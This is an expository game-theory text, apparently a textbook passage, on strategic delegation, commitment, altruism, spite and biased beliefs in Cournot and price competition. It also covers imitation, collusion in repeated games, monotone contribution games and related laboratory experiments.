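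Without production costs, profit would equal sales revenue. So suppose that each Cournot firm has a unit cost of 1 and the price is $2 - s_i - s_j$. Profits are then the same as in the original game, and two managers who maximize profit produce 1/3 each.

If only one owner changes the contract, the best choice is $\alpha = 3/4$. That firm's manager then produces 1/2 and the rival's manager responds with 1/4, as if the first firm had moved first. But the other owner has the same incentive, so in equilibrium both set $\alpha = 4/5$ and each firm produces 2/5. Both owners are worse off than if neither had changed the contract, while customers get more output at a lower price.

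When firms compete on price, each owner wants a manager who will charge more, so that the rival's manager charges more too. Owners therefore set $\alpha$ above 1, which makes managers put extra weight on costs. Suppose firm $i$ sells $3/2 - p_i + p_j/2$ and again has a unit cost of 1, which keeps profits the same as in the price game above. The equilibrium $\alpha$ is 12/11.

| | Output, quantity competition | Profit, quantity competition | Price minus cost, price competition | Profit, price competition |
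|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both reward profit only** | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.667 | 0.444 |
| **One owner changes the contract: that firm** | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.714 | 0.446 |
| **One owner changes the contract: its rival** | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.679 | 0.460 |
| **Both owners change their contracts** | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.727 | 0.463 |

Fershtman and Judd concede that if the Cournot owners could simply order their managers to make 1/3 and knew demand and costs exactly, the ordinary Cournot outcome would also be an equilibrium. One owner's contract cannot influence the other owner's manager if that manager has a fixed order. They consider the sales contracts more plausible when demand or costs are uncertain, because owners then want managers who can adapt.

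The incentive to distort pay also depends on the number of firms. A monopolist has no rival manager to influence, so it rewards profit alone. In the Cournot example, sales get a weight of 20% with two firms and about 9% with ten, and the weight approaches zero as the number of firms grows. Fershtman and Judd compare their model to work by James Brander and Barbara Spencer, in which a government, rather than an owner, distorts domestic firms' incentives so that foreign competitors back down.

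With other contracts, the difference between price and quantity competition disappears. Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, let owners reward managers for their own firm's profit plus some multiple, possibly negative, of the rival's. In the market from the section on firms, where costs were zero, owners would add a third of the rival's profit to the reward of a price-setting manager and subtract a fifth of it from the reward of a quantity-setting manager. In both cases the price is 3/4 and each firm earns 0.469.

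Real owners may not be free to write such contracts. Fershtman and Judd note that paying a manager to raise a competitor's profit could be illegal because it looks like a device for collusion. Aggarwal and Samwick (1996), in *Executive Compensation, Strategic Competition, and Relative Performance Evaluation*, nevertheless argue that competition between firms helps explain why executive pay depends less on performance than one might expect. In their account, shareholders keep incentives weak because strong ones would make executives compete too hard.

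### Commitments others can see and believe

A commitment works only if the other player knows about it and doesn't expect it to change. Once the Cournot follower has produced 1/4, the leader would like to cut output from 1/2 to 3/8, which would raise its profit from 0.125 to 0.141. A follower who expected that would have produced more. Likewise, if the rival's manager produces 2/5, an owner who secretly returned to rewarding profit would earn 0.09 instead of 0.08. Fershtman and Judd therefore assume that managers know each other's contracts. They argue that firms seldom change contracts, so managers would learn them over time, and that every owner wants the rival to know its manager's contract.

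Some choices are easier to make binding in one direction than in the other. Romano and Yildirim (2005) study games in which players can add to their first choice but not reduce it. When firms sell complementary products and choose quantities, a leader wants to produce more than in the simultaneous game, and it can commit credibly by making the goods first. The flatmate who wants to lead by doing less has a harder time committing, because someone who does nothing in the morning can still work in the afternoon unless they have lent out the tools.

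Even a small chance that the follower misreads the leader's output can eliminate the advantage of moving first. Kyle Bagwell showed this in 1995 for equilibria in which neither player randomizes. Suppose the follower is certain the leader will make 1/2, but sees the leader's output with some error, so that any reading is possible. The follower would attribute any other reading to error and make 1/4 regardless. But then the leader, unable to influence the follower, would rather make 3/8. The only output from which the leader would not want to deviate is the Cournot output, 1/3.

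Moving first can also hurt the leader by revealing what it knows. *First Mover Disadvantages with Private Information* (Gal-Or, 1987) studies a quantity leader that knows something about demand that the follower doesn't. The follower would take a large output as a sign of strong demand and produce more, so the leader produces less to make demand look weak. The follower infers the true demand anyway, but the leader still has to produce less, because the follower would now take a normal output as a sign of very strong demand. In a wide range of cases, the follower ends up better off than the leader, although quantity competition would otherwise favour the firm that moves first.

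## Altruism, spite and biased beliefs

A shopkeeper who likes the shopkeeper across the road is less inclined to enter a price war. If the rival knows this, the goodwill works much like a public commitment to charge more, which can be profitable. Spite and mistaken beliefs can also act as profitable commitments if the opponent can see them.

Suppose player $i$ maximizes

$$\pi_i + r_i \pi_j,$$

where $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$ are still the players' *material* payoffs, such as profits. Player $i$ is altruistic if $r_i$ is positive, spiteful if it is negative, and selfish if it is zero.

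In the price game where firm $i$ sells $1 - p_i + p_j/2$, the best response becomes $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1 + r_i}{4}p_j$, so an altruist charges more. Against a selfish rival, the most profitable weight is 5/19, or about 0.26. A firm with that weight charges 5/7, as it would if it moved first, and earns 0.446 instead of the 0.444 it would earn if it were selfish. In the Cournot game, the most profitable weight against a selfish rival is $-1$. A firm with that weight produces 1/2, the same as a leader, and earns 1/8 instead of 1/9.

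To see where these signs come from, compare an altruist with a leader. When deciding whether to raise $s_1$, a leader counts the effect on its own payoff of player 2's response, which is $\frac{\partial \pi_1}{\partial s_2}$ times the slope $b$ of player 2's best response. An altruist instead counts $r_1 \frac{\partial \pi_2}{\partial s_1}$. The two agree if

$$r_1 = b \, \frac{\partial \pi_1 / \partial s_2}{\partial \pi_2 / \partial s_1},$$

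and the sign of the right-hand side is the sign product. Altruism therefore pays if the sign product is positive, and spite pays if it is negative.

### Which preferences would spread?

Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, model preferences as evolving. Players act rationally on their preferences, and those who do better materially become more common. Bester and Güth find that the outcome depends on whether strategies are complements or substitutes. Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, reviews three decades of such work.

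The table shows the weights at which neither player would gain from caring a little more or less about the other, when both can see each other's preferences.

| | Weight on the other's payoff | Strategy if selfish | Strategy with this weight | Payoff if selfish | Payoff with this weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Price competition** | 1/3 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.444 | 0.469 |
| **Cournot firms** | −1/3 | 0.333 | 0.375 | 0.111 | 0.094 |
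| **Flatmates** | −1/3 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.444 | 0.375 |

Spite is individually profitable in the last two games but leaves both players worse off.

In 2000, Friedel Bolle and Alex Possajennikov extended Bester and Güth's model to cover spite. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* summarizes this work as showing that altruism is stable when the externality is positive and spite is stable when it is negative. This summary is correct if the payoff is $s_i(1 - s_i + k s_j)$, as in the price and Cournot games, because the externality and the slope of the best response both have the sign of $k$. It is wrong for the flatmates. Each flatmate's work helps the other, but spite is an advantage because a flatmate who does less gets the other to do more.

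A spiteful Cournot firm also earns more than its selfish rival, which earns only 1/16 in the example above. Levent Koçkesen, Efe Ok and Rajiv Sethi proved a general version in 2000. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (Milchtaich, 2012) describes their result for two identical Cournot firms competing with strategic substitutes. In any equilibrium, a firm that also cares about how its profit compares with the average earns more than a rival that cares only about its own profit.

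### When more altruism makes everyone poorer

Milchtaich asks what happens when the degree of altruism, $r$, rises equally for everyone in a group. In the simple Cournot game, profits rise, as expected. Each firm produces $1/(3 + r)$, which falls from 1/3 to 1/4 as $r$ rises from 0 to 1.

But take the price curve $Q^{-3} + Q^{-3/2}$ from the section on firms, which gave two firms an unstable equilibrium.

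| Weight on the other firm's profit | Output per firm | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (mild spite) | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 (mild altruism) | 0.97 | 0.49 |

Altruism still makes each firm want to produce less at any given output of its rival, so it lowers the best-response curve. But at this equilibrium the curve is steeper than the line where both outputs are equal, so lowering the curve moves the crossing point to a higher output.

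Milchtaich proves that, under some technical conditions, a gradual increase in shared altruism raises payoffs or leaves them unchanged if the equilibria along the way are stable, and lowers them if the equilibria are "definitely unstable". In a Cournot game with two identical firms, altruism can't reduce profits below their level when both firms are selfish if total revenue is a concave function of total output, as it is when the price falls linearly as output rises.

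Milchtaich also gives an example of the unstable case, a public good with increasing returns. Suppose that each member of a large population can give up to one unit, and that average giving of $y$ produces $y + y^2$ of the good. Each person puts a weight of $r$ on what their gift adds to the good and $1 - r$ on what they give up, so they want to give if $r(1 + 2y)$ exceeds $1 - r$. This holds when average giving is above 1/4 if $r = 0.4$, and above 1/9 if $r = 0.45$. More altruism thus reduces giving at the intermediate equilibrium from 1/4 to 1/9. But that equilibrium is a tipping point, above which everyone wants to give everything. Lowering it makes full giving easier to reach, so the fall in giving matters only if the group somehow stays exactly at the equilibrium.

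### Useful mistakes about the other player

The players in Heller and Winter's *biased-belief equilibrium* care only about their own payoffs but can be wrong about each other. Each has a distortion function $\psi_i$. If the opponent plays $s_j$, player $i$ believes that the opponent plays $\psi_i(s_j)$. The function is continuous and never decreasing, so a player who sees the opponent's strategy change can misjudge the size of the change but not its direction. An equilibrium has to meet two conditions:

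1. Each player's strategy is a best response to what that player believes the opponent is doing.
2. Neither player could get a higher material payoff by having a different distortion function, once both have adjusted to it.

The new distortion function may lead to several outcomes. The second condition excludes those in which the opponent reacts to a change they can't perceive, and requires only that the player who changed fails to gain in at least one of the rest.

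In the Cournot game, accurate beliefs on both sides fail the second condition. If firm 1 became convinced that its rival produces nothing no matter what, it would produce 1/2, and the response of the rival, whose beliefs are still accurate, would raise firm 1's profit from 1/9 to 1/8. The ordinary equilibrium can survive if each firm is instead certain that the other produces 1/3 no matter what. Their beliefs are then correct, but neither firm can gain by trying to influence the other.

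Which mistakes are useful? Suppose the strategies are labelled so that both externalities are positive. Player 1 then wants player 2 to do more. This means doing more than the best response if player 2's best response slopes up, and less if it slopes down. For a false belief to push player 1 in the right direction, it must be too optimistic if the two best responses slope the same way, and too pessimistic if they slope in opposite ways. Heller and Winter prove the following, apart from cases where players are at the limits of what they can do:

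| Best responses | Strategies, compared with the best response to what the opponent really does | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| **Both slope up** | Both at least as high | Wishful |
| **Both slope down** | Both at most as high | Wishful |
| **Player 1's slopes up, player 2's slopes down** | Player 1's at most as high, player 2's at least as high | Pessimistic |

In the example of the two shops on a street, each normally charges 1 and earns 0.5. Suppose prices can't exceed 3, and each shop believes that a rival who charges $s$ is charging $2s - 1$, for any $s$ between 1/2 and 2. Its best response to that belief is $s$, so it matches the rival's real price. If each also treats any price above 2 as a price of 3, both can charge 2 and earn 1, each believing that the other is charging 3. A shop that cut its price to 1.5 would earn 1.125 if the other stayed at 2, but the other matches the cut, so the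 first shop earns only 0.75.

In the Cournot game, wishful thinking means underestimating the rival's output. If both firms underestimate it by $x$, each produces $(1 + x)/3$. With $x = 0.1$, each earns 0.098 instead of 0.111. Shared underestimates can't exceed about 0.28, because beyond that each firm would earn less than the 1/16 it can always get by estimating its rival's output correctly. If one firm is more optimistic than the other, it produces more and so earns more than its rival, whereas the more optimistic of the two shops earns less.

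Heller and Winter illustrate pessimism with a version of matching pennies in which showing heads gives the other player an extra 3. In the ordinary equilibrium, both players show heads half the time and each get 1.5 on average. In one kind of biased equilibrium, both show heads more often, but each believes the other shows heads only half the time. If both show heads three quarters of the time, the matcher gets 2.5 on average and the other player gets 2.

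No biased belief can sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is the best response to any belief.

Heller and Winter argue that players may not correct a mistaken belief that benefits them, because experience can reinforce it. They suggest that people maintain their biases, and reveal them to others, by reading partisan newspapers, following an ideology, or having a naive or narcissistic personality. This is more convincing for vague impressions of a rival's intentions than for beliefs about output figures that anyone can look up.

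### Useful mistakes about customers

Firms may find it harder to notice when they misjudge demand. *Naive Analytics Equilibrium* (Berman and Heller, 2020) gives an example with two firms that have no production costs. At prices $x_i$ and $x_j$, firm $i$ sells $20 - x_i + 0.8x_j$ on average. Each firm hires an analyst to test how customers respond to discounts. The staff tend to offer the discounts on slow days, when they have more time to change the price tags. An analyst who doesn't correct for this sees disappointing sales on discount days and concludes that customers care less about price than they do.

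Suppose a naive analyst estimates that a price rise loses only 60% of the sales it really does.

| | Firm's price | Rival's price | Firm's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both analysts accurate** | 17 | 17 | 277 | 277 |
| **Only the firm's analyst naive** | 22 | 19 | 287 | 351 |
| **Both analysts naive** | 25 | 25 | 375 | 375 |

A firm earns more with a naive analyst than with an accurate one, whether its rival's analyst is accurate (287 against 277) or naive (375 against 351). A firm that replaces its analyst whenever profits disappoint will therefore tend to end up with a naive one. Another badly designed test will confirm that its price is right.

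Berman and Heller prove a general result for games with monotone externalities, under further conditions on payoffs and best responses. With strategic complements, the biases push firms toward actions that help their rivals, and everyone earns more than in some ordinary equilibrium. With strategic substitutes, they push firms toward actions that hurt their rivals, and everyone earns less if both equilibria are symmetric.

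The makers of coffee machines and capsules illustrate the second case. Their best responses slope down, and each would hire an analyst who estimates the sales lost from a price rise at 87% of the true figure. Both prices then rise from 0.40 to 0.42 and both profits fall from 0.160 to 0.155, so the makers and their customers are all worse off.

The model also implies that firms overestimate how well advertising works. Berman and Heller (2025), in *Naive analytics*, apply the argument to estimates made by algorithms. The resulting prices can be the same as when owners distort their managers' pay, but an outsider looking inside the firm should see a difference. A firm that distorts pay knows its demand but rewards something other than profit, while a firm with naive analytics rewards profit but misjudges its demand. Berman and Heller think studies of real firms fit the second explanation better.

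### Settling for good enough

Halpern and colleagues allow a milder departure from self-interest, in which players may treat a range of payoffs as equally good but never prefer a worse payoff to a better one. In their prisoner's dilemma from the first section, defecting against a cooperator raises a player's payoff only from 10 to 11. If both players treat all payoffs of 10 or more as equally good, neither has a reason to defect when the other cooperates. If one became greedier and defected, the other's payoff would fall to 0, so the other would defect too and both would end up with 1.

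As with beliefs, each player's way of grouping payoffs must be a best response to the other's. Halpern and colleagues show that if externalities are monotone and neither player plays a best response in material terms, each treats the other better than they would by playing one, except in cases at the limits of the strategy range. This holds for both strategic complements and strategic substitutes.

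Suppose player 1 is treating player 2 worse than a best response would. Let player 2 move slightly towards their own best response, which raises their payoff. If player 1 reacts at all, it must be to get a higher payoff, so player 1 moves towards their own best response, which helps player 2. Player 2 therefore gains from the move, so the original outcome wasn't an equilibrium.

In the Cournot game, both firms can produce 1/4 and earn 1/8 if each regards any profit of at least 1/8 as good enough. If one firm produces more, its rival is no longer satisfied and best-responds, and even a leader can't earn more than 1/8 against a rival that best-responds. Biased beliefs can't produce this outcome, because with strategic substitutes they only make firms harsher. A biased player usually still has a single best response, while a satisfied player is willing to choose anything within a range, including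 something kinder.

If only one Cournot firm ignores differences in payoffs, the result is the opposite. That firm can keep making 1/2 while its rival best-responds with 1/4. Halpern and colleagues find that, with strategic substitutes, when only one player departs from best-responding, it is always in the direction that harms the other. They interpret this as a threat, and departures by both players as a pair of promises.

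### Players who want to beat their rivals

Sometimes what matters is doing better than a rival, as when a company promotes whichever of two managers earns more. Each then maximizes $\pi_i - \pi_j$, the same goal as with a weight of $-1$. A higher $s_i$ changes this difference at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \pi_i}{\partial s_i} - \frac{\partial \pi_j}{\partial s_i}.$$

At an interior equilibrium between selfish players, the first term is zero. Players who want to beat each other therefore do more if the externality is negative and less if it is positive, whether best responses slope up or down.

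As the section on firms showed, Cournot firms with this goal make 1/2 each, and the price falls to zero. For the flatmates, the difference in payoffs is

$$(1 - g_i)(g_i + g_j) - (1 - g_j)(g_i + g_j) = g_j^2 - g_i^2,$$

so neither does any work.

| | Externality | Best responses of selfish players | Strategy if selfish | Strategy if trying to win | Payoff if selfish | Payoff if trying to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
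| **Cournot firms** | − | Slope down | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.111 | 0 |
| **Arms race** | − | Slope up | Any equal level | As many arms as possible | Depends on the level | Lowest of any equal level |
| **Price competition** | + | Slope up | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.444 | 0.375 |
| **Flatmates** | + | Slope down | 1/3 | 0 | 0.444 | 0 |

Players can reach the same outcome without wanting to beat anyone, if they simply copy whoever is doing best. Suppose both Cournot firms produce 1/3 and one tries 0.4. Its profit falls from 0.111 to 0.107, but its rival's falls further, to 0.089. The rival therefore copies the larger firm, and both now earn 0.08. This can repeat until both produce 1/2. If one of them then cuts back to 0.45, it earns 0.0225 while the other earns 0.025, so the other firm doesn't copy the cut.

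Mark Schaffer argued in 1989 that profit-maximizing firms need not be the ones that survive, because a firm can gain on its rivals by hurting them more than itself. In 1997, Fernando Vega-Redondo showed that if identical Cournot firms copy the most profitable one and occasionally experiment, in the long run they produce the competitive output almost all the time. Burkhard Hehenkamp, Wolfgang Leininger and Possajennikov applied the idea to the Tullock contest in 2004. With $n$ players and a prize of $V$, the evolutionarily stable spending is $V/n$ each, so total spending equals the prize, as it does when two players each care only about beating the other.

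Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler tested imitation in the laboratory in 1999. Groups of four firms chose quantities in a market where total output would be 79.2 in the Cournot equilibrium and 99 if everyone copied the most profitable firm. Players behaved more competitively when they had more information about each other's quantities and profits, and less competitively when they knew more about demand and costs. Some players imitated success when they could see it, while others best-responded.

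Which behaviour spreads depends on whom players copy. The firm that tried producing 0.4 beat its own rival but earned less than firms in similar markets where both still produced 1/3. If firms copied the best performer across many markets, nobody would copy it. The altruistic price-setter from the start of this section earns 0.446, which is less than its selfish rival's 0.460 but more than the 0.444 earned by selfish firms in other markets. Copying within a market would therefore eliminate its altruism, while copying across markets would favour it.

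### If nobody can see what you care about

Altruism, spite and bias worked as commitments above because the other player reacted to them. But if a spiteful Cournot firm produces 1/2 and its rival, unaware of the spite, stays at 1/3, the spiteful firm earns 1/12 instead of 1/9. Similarly, the price-setter who charges 5/7 against an unsuspecting rival's 2/3 earns 0.442 instead of 0.444. When preferences are hidden and opponents are drawn at random from a large population, a player can't do better than to be selfish.

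A player can gain from a small departure from equilibrium even if the other player only sometimes notices it. Suppose a Cournot firm has to stick to one output, and its rival notices that output with probability 1/10 and otherwise produces the usual 1/3. The firm does best by producing about 0.342. But this raises its profit by less than a tenth of one percent, so even a small cost of being different would cancel the gain. Halpern and colleagues find that all their results still hold if each player is likely enough to notice a change in the other, but that only ordinary equilibria remain if the chance is close to zero.

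When preferences are visible, players also have a reason to misrepresent them. Every Cournot firm would like its rival to think it is spiteful, so the rival has little reason to believe a firm that merely says it is.

### When like meets like

Hidden altruism can survive if altruists tend to meet other altruists, as relatives do. Suppose you meet someone with your own preferences with probability $\sigma$, and a random member of the population otherwise. If your preferences lead you to choose a slightly higher strategy, then with probability $\sigma$ your opponent does the same. Your average payoff changes at the rate

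$$\frac{\partial \pi_i}{\partial s_i} + \sigma \frac{\partial \pi_i}{\partial s_j}.$$

In a symmetric game, this is zero exactly at the equilibrium between two altruists with weight $\sigma$. With $\sigma = 1/2$, Cournot firms would produce 2/7 instead of 1/3, and flatmates would work 3/7 of the day instead of 1/3. Both changes help the other player, even though best responses slope down in both games.

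Biologists know a simple version of this as Hamilton's rule. If an act lowers the actor's fitness by $c$ and raises a relative's by $b$, natural selection favours it when their relatedness exceeds $c/b$. For full siblings, whose relatedness is 1/2, the relative's gain must be more than twice the actor's loss.

A player whom economists call *Homo moralis* would often behave like an altruist. This player gives weight $\sigma$ to the payoff they would get if the other player did as they do, and $1 - \sigma$ to their actual payoff. In smooth games the two kinds of player satisfy the same condition at a symmetric interior equilibrium, but they can differ in a stag hunt. With the payoffs from the first section, a hunter whose partner chases hares loses 2 by switching to the stag, while the partner gains only 1. Two altruists can therefore get stuck chasing hares, even if each values the other's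 payoff as much as their own. A *Homo moralis* with $\sigma$ above 1/2 would go for the stag, because they give enough weight to the payoff of 4 from hunting it together to outweigh the loss from hunting it alone.

If preferences are visible as well, the slope of the best response matters again. Let $b$ now be the slope when both players have weight $r$. Raising one player's $r$ slightly moves that player's strategy, and the opponent responds by $b$ times as much. With probability $\sigma$, the opponent's $r$ is higher too. Setting the total effect on the player's material payoff to zero gives

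$$r = \frac{\sigma + b}{1 + \sigma b}.$$

The table compares the resulting weights with those for hidden preferences. In the middle row, giving $s_i$ units lowers player $i$'s own payoff by $s_i^2$ and raises the other player's by $s_i$, so neither player's giving affects the other's incentives.

| | Hidden, random opponents | Hidden, $\sigma = 1/2$ | Visible, random opponents | Visible, $\sigma = 1/2$ |
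|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Price competition** | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.77 |
| **Gifts: $s_j - s_i^2$** | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| **Cournot firms** | 0 | 1/2 | −1/3 | 0 |

Two siblings who set prices and know each other well would care about each other more than their relatedness alone suggests. In the Cournot game, the advantage of visible spite exactly cancels the advantage of kindness to one's own type, so the siblings would compete like strangers.

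## Repeated play and laboratory experiments

If two Cournot firms each produce 1/4, they earn 1/8 each, more than the 1/9 they earn in equilibrium. They can't sustain this in a single meeting, because each would rather produce 3/8 while the other produces 1/4. If they meet every day, though, a firm that overproduces today may earn less tomorrow because the other retaliates by producing more.

The *discount factor* $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much future profits matter today. A profit of 1 tomorrow is worth $\delta$ today, a profit of 1 the day after is worth $\delta^2$, and so on. The discount factor can reflect impatience or the chance that the game continues for another day.

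Suppose both firms make 1/4 until one of them makes something else, and both make 1/3 every day after that. A firm that cheats makes 3/8 and earns 9/64, a gain of 1/64. From the next day on it earns 1/9 instead of 1/8, a loss of 1/72 a day. Cheating doesn't pay if

$$\frac{1}{64} \le \frac{\delta}{1 - \delta} \cdot \frac{1}{72},$$

which means that $\delta$ must be at least 9/17, or about 0.53. The threat is believable because making 1/3 each is an equilibrium.

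Less patient firms can still collude a little. With $\delta = 0.3$, the best they can sustain with this threat is for each to produce 0.287 and earn 0.122. Larger cartels need more patience. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a chapter on cartels, derives the threshold for any number of firms. Without production costs, the threshold is about 0.75 for ten firms and 0.96 for a hundred.

The price-setting firms with substitute products and the flatmates have the same threshold as the Cournot firms. In both games, a player who cheats gains 1/16 once and loses 1/18 every day afterwards, and both figures are four times those in the Cournot game. The games differ in the sign of the externality and in the slope of the best response, but with these numbers neither difference makes collusion harder to sustain.

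### The worst that one player can do to another

Could the firms threaten each other with something worse than the equilibrium? They could, but there is a limit. A player's *minmax payoff* is the lowest payoff to which opponents can hold a player who best-responds to them:

$$\min_{s_j} \max_{s_i} \pi_i(s_i, s_j).$$

Ray (2006) explains in *Repeated Games* that no punishment can push a player's average payoff below this level, because the player could best-respond in every round.

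Monotone externalities make player $i$'s minmax payoff easy to find. If a higher $s_j$ always harms player $i$, the highest possible $s_j$ is the harshest strategy, whatever player $i$ does. If a higher $s_j$ always helps, the lowest is the harshest. The minmax payoff is what player $i$ gets from the best response to that endpoint. With several opponents, each chooses the endpoint that harms player $i$. In most other games, finding the minmax payoff requires searching through all the opponent's strategies, including random ones. In matching pennies, for example, the harshest strategy is to show heads with probability one half.

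| Game | Harshest strategy | Best response to it | Minmax payoff | Equilibrium payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cournot firms | Make 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/9 |
| Price competition | Charge 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 4/9 |
| Flatmates | Do no work | 1/2 | 1/4 | 4/9 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |

Because the same endpoint is the worst for every $s_i$, a player can also guarantee the minmax payoff by playing the maximin strategy, without knowing what the opponent will do.

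In the prisoner's dilemma the equilibrium is already the harshest punishment. Ray points out that this is also true of price competition between firms with identical products, which earn nothing in equilibrium. Two such firms can share the market at the monopoly price if $\delta$ is at least 1/2, and $n$ firms can if it is at least $1 - 1/n$. The threshold is the same for any price between cost and the monopoly price, because a lower price reduces the profit from colluding and the gain from undercutting in the same proportion. Firms can even sustain prices above the monopoly level, though this takes more patience.

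### Short, harsh punishments

In the other three games in the table, equilibrium is milder than the worst possible punishment, so players can threaten something harsher than a return to equilibrium. Suppose the Cournot firms respond to any cheating by producing 1 each for one day, then go back to 1/4 each. If either firm doesn't take part in the punishment, they repeat it the next day. Assume the price can't fall below zero, so both firms earn nothing on the day of punishment.

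A firm that cheats gains 1/64 today and loses 1/8 tomorrow, so collusion holds if $\delta$ is at least 1/8, far below 9/17. Both firms have reason to carry out the punishment. When one produces 1, the price is zero whatever the other produces, so a firm that skips the punishment earns nothing and only delays the return to collusion.

Dilip Abreu analysed such "stick-and-carrot" punishments in 1986. If production has a small cost, the punishment can be harsher, because the firms sell at a loss. In MIT OpenCourseWare's calculation, they can choose a loss just large enough to cancel the value of all later profits. A firm that cheats then earns nothing overall from the next day on, and the threshold for two firms falls to 1/9. No punishment could lower it further, because zero is the minmax payoff. *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2010) makes the same point about the best punishments for patient firms.

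A one-day price war may not be enough to prevent cheating in a larger cartel, where each member has more to gain by cheating. With five firms and no costs, it works only if $\delta$ is at least 0.8. Permanent reversion to equilibrium works if $\delta$ is at least 0.64, and a two-day price war works if $\delta$ is at least about 0.52.

Firms can also punish the cheat more harshly than everyone else. Ray uses an example of Abreu's in which two firms each choose a low, medium or high output. Both earn 10 a day if they keep output low and 7 in equilibrium, and a firm whose rival produces the high output can get at most 0. The threat of returning to equilibrium sustains the low outputs if $\delta$ is at least 5/8, and the threat of one day of high output by both firms sustains them if $\delta$ is at least 3/5. But $\delta$ need only be at least 4/7 if the cheat has to produce the medium output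 for a day while the rival produces the high one, and then the low output ever after while the rival produces the medium one. The cheat gets $-4$ on the first day and 3 a day after that, while the rival gets 5 and then 15 a day, so the rival is willing to carry out the punishment.

These results don't determine which of the outcomes that players could sustain will actually occur. When players are patient enough, a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria of the repeated game, and playing the one-shot equilibrium in every round is always one of them.

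### When strategies can only rise

With positive externalities, punishing someone means doing less for them. But donors can't take back bricks they have given to a building, and a country that has destroyed its missiles can't quickly get them back. Gale (2001), in *Monotone games with positive spillovers*, studied repeated games in which strategies can rise or stay the same but never fall. (This is yet another meaning of "monotone game".)

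The rule prevents players from withdrawing cooperation they have already given, but this also means they cannot punish each other by withdrawing it. They can only threaten to stop increasing their cooperation.

Gale assumed that players care only about where they end up, not how long it takes. Matthews (2011) states the main theorem in *Achievable Outcomes of Dynamic Contribution Games*: players can reach an outcome in the long run if and only if some path of rising strategies leads to it and, at every point on that path, no player would do better by going on alone. Lockwood and Thomas (2002) note in *Gradualism and Irreversibility* that with two players, the reachable outcomes include every efficient outcome that leaves both at least as well off as they could be on their own.

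Lockwood and Thomas ask what happens when delay matters. In one of their examples, player $i$'s payoff in each round is

$$s_j - \tfrac{1}{2}s_i^2,$$

and both start at 0, where they get nothing. Both would do best at 1, where each gets 1/2. If strategies could fall again, they could go straight to 1 whenever $\delta$ was at least 1/2. If they can't fall, a player who stays at 0 while the other jumps to 1 gets a payoff of 1 forever. The players therefore have to go in steps, with each step rewarded by the other's next one.

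On the best path that both players would follow, the lasting cost of a step equals $\delta$ times the benefit of the other's next step:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(s_t^2 - s_{t-1}^2\right) = \delta\,(s_{t+1} - s_t).$$

With $\delta = 0.8$, both players move to 0.40 in the first round, then to 0.50, 0.56, 0.59 and 0.62, and slowly approach 0.8 without reaching it.

The players stop short of 1 because each step has to be made worthwhile by the next. At a level $s$, a small step lowers the player's payoff by about $s$ times its size, so the next step has to be at least $s/0.8$ times as large. Above 0.8, each step would have to be larger than the one before, and cooperation would grow past any sensible level. The loss from stopping at 0.8 is small here, since each player gets 0.48 a round instead of the 0.50 available at 1, and it shrinks as players become more patient.

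This depends on smooth payoffs. If payoffs rise in a straight line up to some level of cooperation and then stop rising, Lockwood and Thomas find that patient players approach full efficiency, while players whose discount factor is below a critical value don't cooperate at all.

Matthews extends these results to more players. With smooth payoffs, discounting and strictly positive externalities, no equilibrium reaches an efficient outcome exactly. Players can come close to one only if no group has to contribute so much that it would do better by contributing on its own. In a standard public-good setting with short enough rounds, players can get close to an efficient outcome in very little time, even though they need many steps.

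Negative externalities would reverse the problem. If raising a strategy harms the other player and can't be undone, players start out cooperating and can always punish each other severely by raising their strategies further.

### Four matched games in the laboratory

If everyone knows which round is the last, the threat of punishment does little to restrain players. Nobody can be punished after the last round, so everyone plays the equilibrium in that round, whatever happened before. Players therefore have no reason to hold back in the second-to-last round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Ray notes that this argument applies to any game with a single equilibrium, including Cournot competition.

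Laboratory players often cooperate anyway until near the end. One explanation, proposed by David Kreps and colleagues in 1982, is that a few people cooperate with those who cooperate with them, so even a selfish player may do well to cooperate for a while.

In earlier experiments, firms that set prices colluded more than firms that set quantities. Potters and Suetens designed the four laboratory games mentioned above to find out whether the externality or the slope caused the difference.

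Potters and Suetens recruited 110 students in Tilburg in 2004. Each kept the same anonymous partner for one practice round and 30 paid rounds, and knew how many rounds there would be. In each round, the two partners each chose a number from 0 to 28, then learned each other's choice and payoff. They had a payoff table and an on-screen calculator.

The four games had the same benchmarks:

- In equilibrium both players chose 14 and earned 27.71 points each.
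- At the joint-payoff maximum both chose 25.5 if the externality was positive and 2.5 if it was negative, and earned 41.94.
- A player who best-responded to a fully cooperative partner earned 60.14.
- Best responses had a slope of 0.30 with complements and −0.30 with substitutes.

If players punish deviations by reverting to the one-shot equilibrium, they can sustain full cooperation in an infinitely repeated version of any of these games only if the discount factor is at least 0.56. The minmax payoffs are also nearly equal, at about −1 point. The standard theory of collusion therefore gives no reason to expect more cooperation in one game than in another.

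Potters and Suetens measured cooperation by where a pair's average choice fell on a scale with the equilibrium at 0 and the joint-payoff maximum at 1. The table gives the averages over the 30 rounds.

| | Negative externality | Positive externality | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strategic substitutes** | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| **Strategic complements** | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

The sign of the externality made no significant difference to cooperation, while the slope more than doubled it. The experiment could have missed a modest effect of the sign, because each game had only 13 or 14 pairs and pairs within a game varied a great deal.

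The groups' choices hardly differed at the start. The difference emerged as players reacted to each other and was largest at the end, when players under strategic substitutes made harsher choices than they would in equilibrium.

| | Substitutes | Complements |
|---|---|---|
| **First round** | 0.23 | 0.34 |
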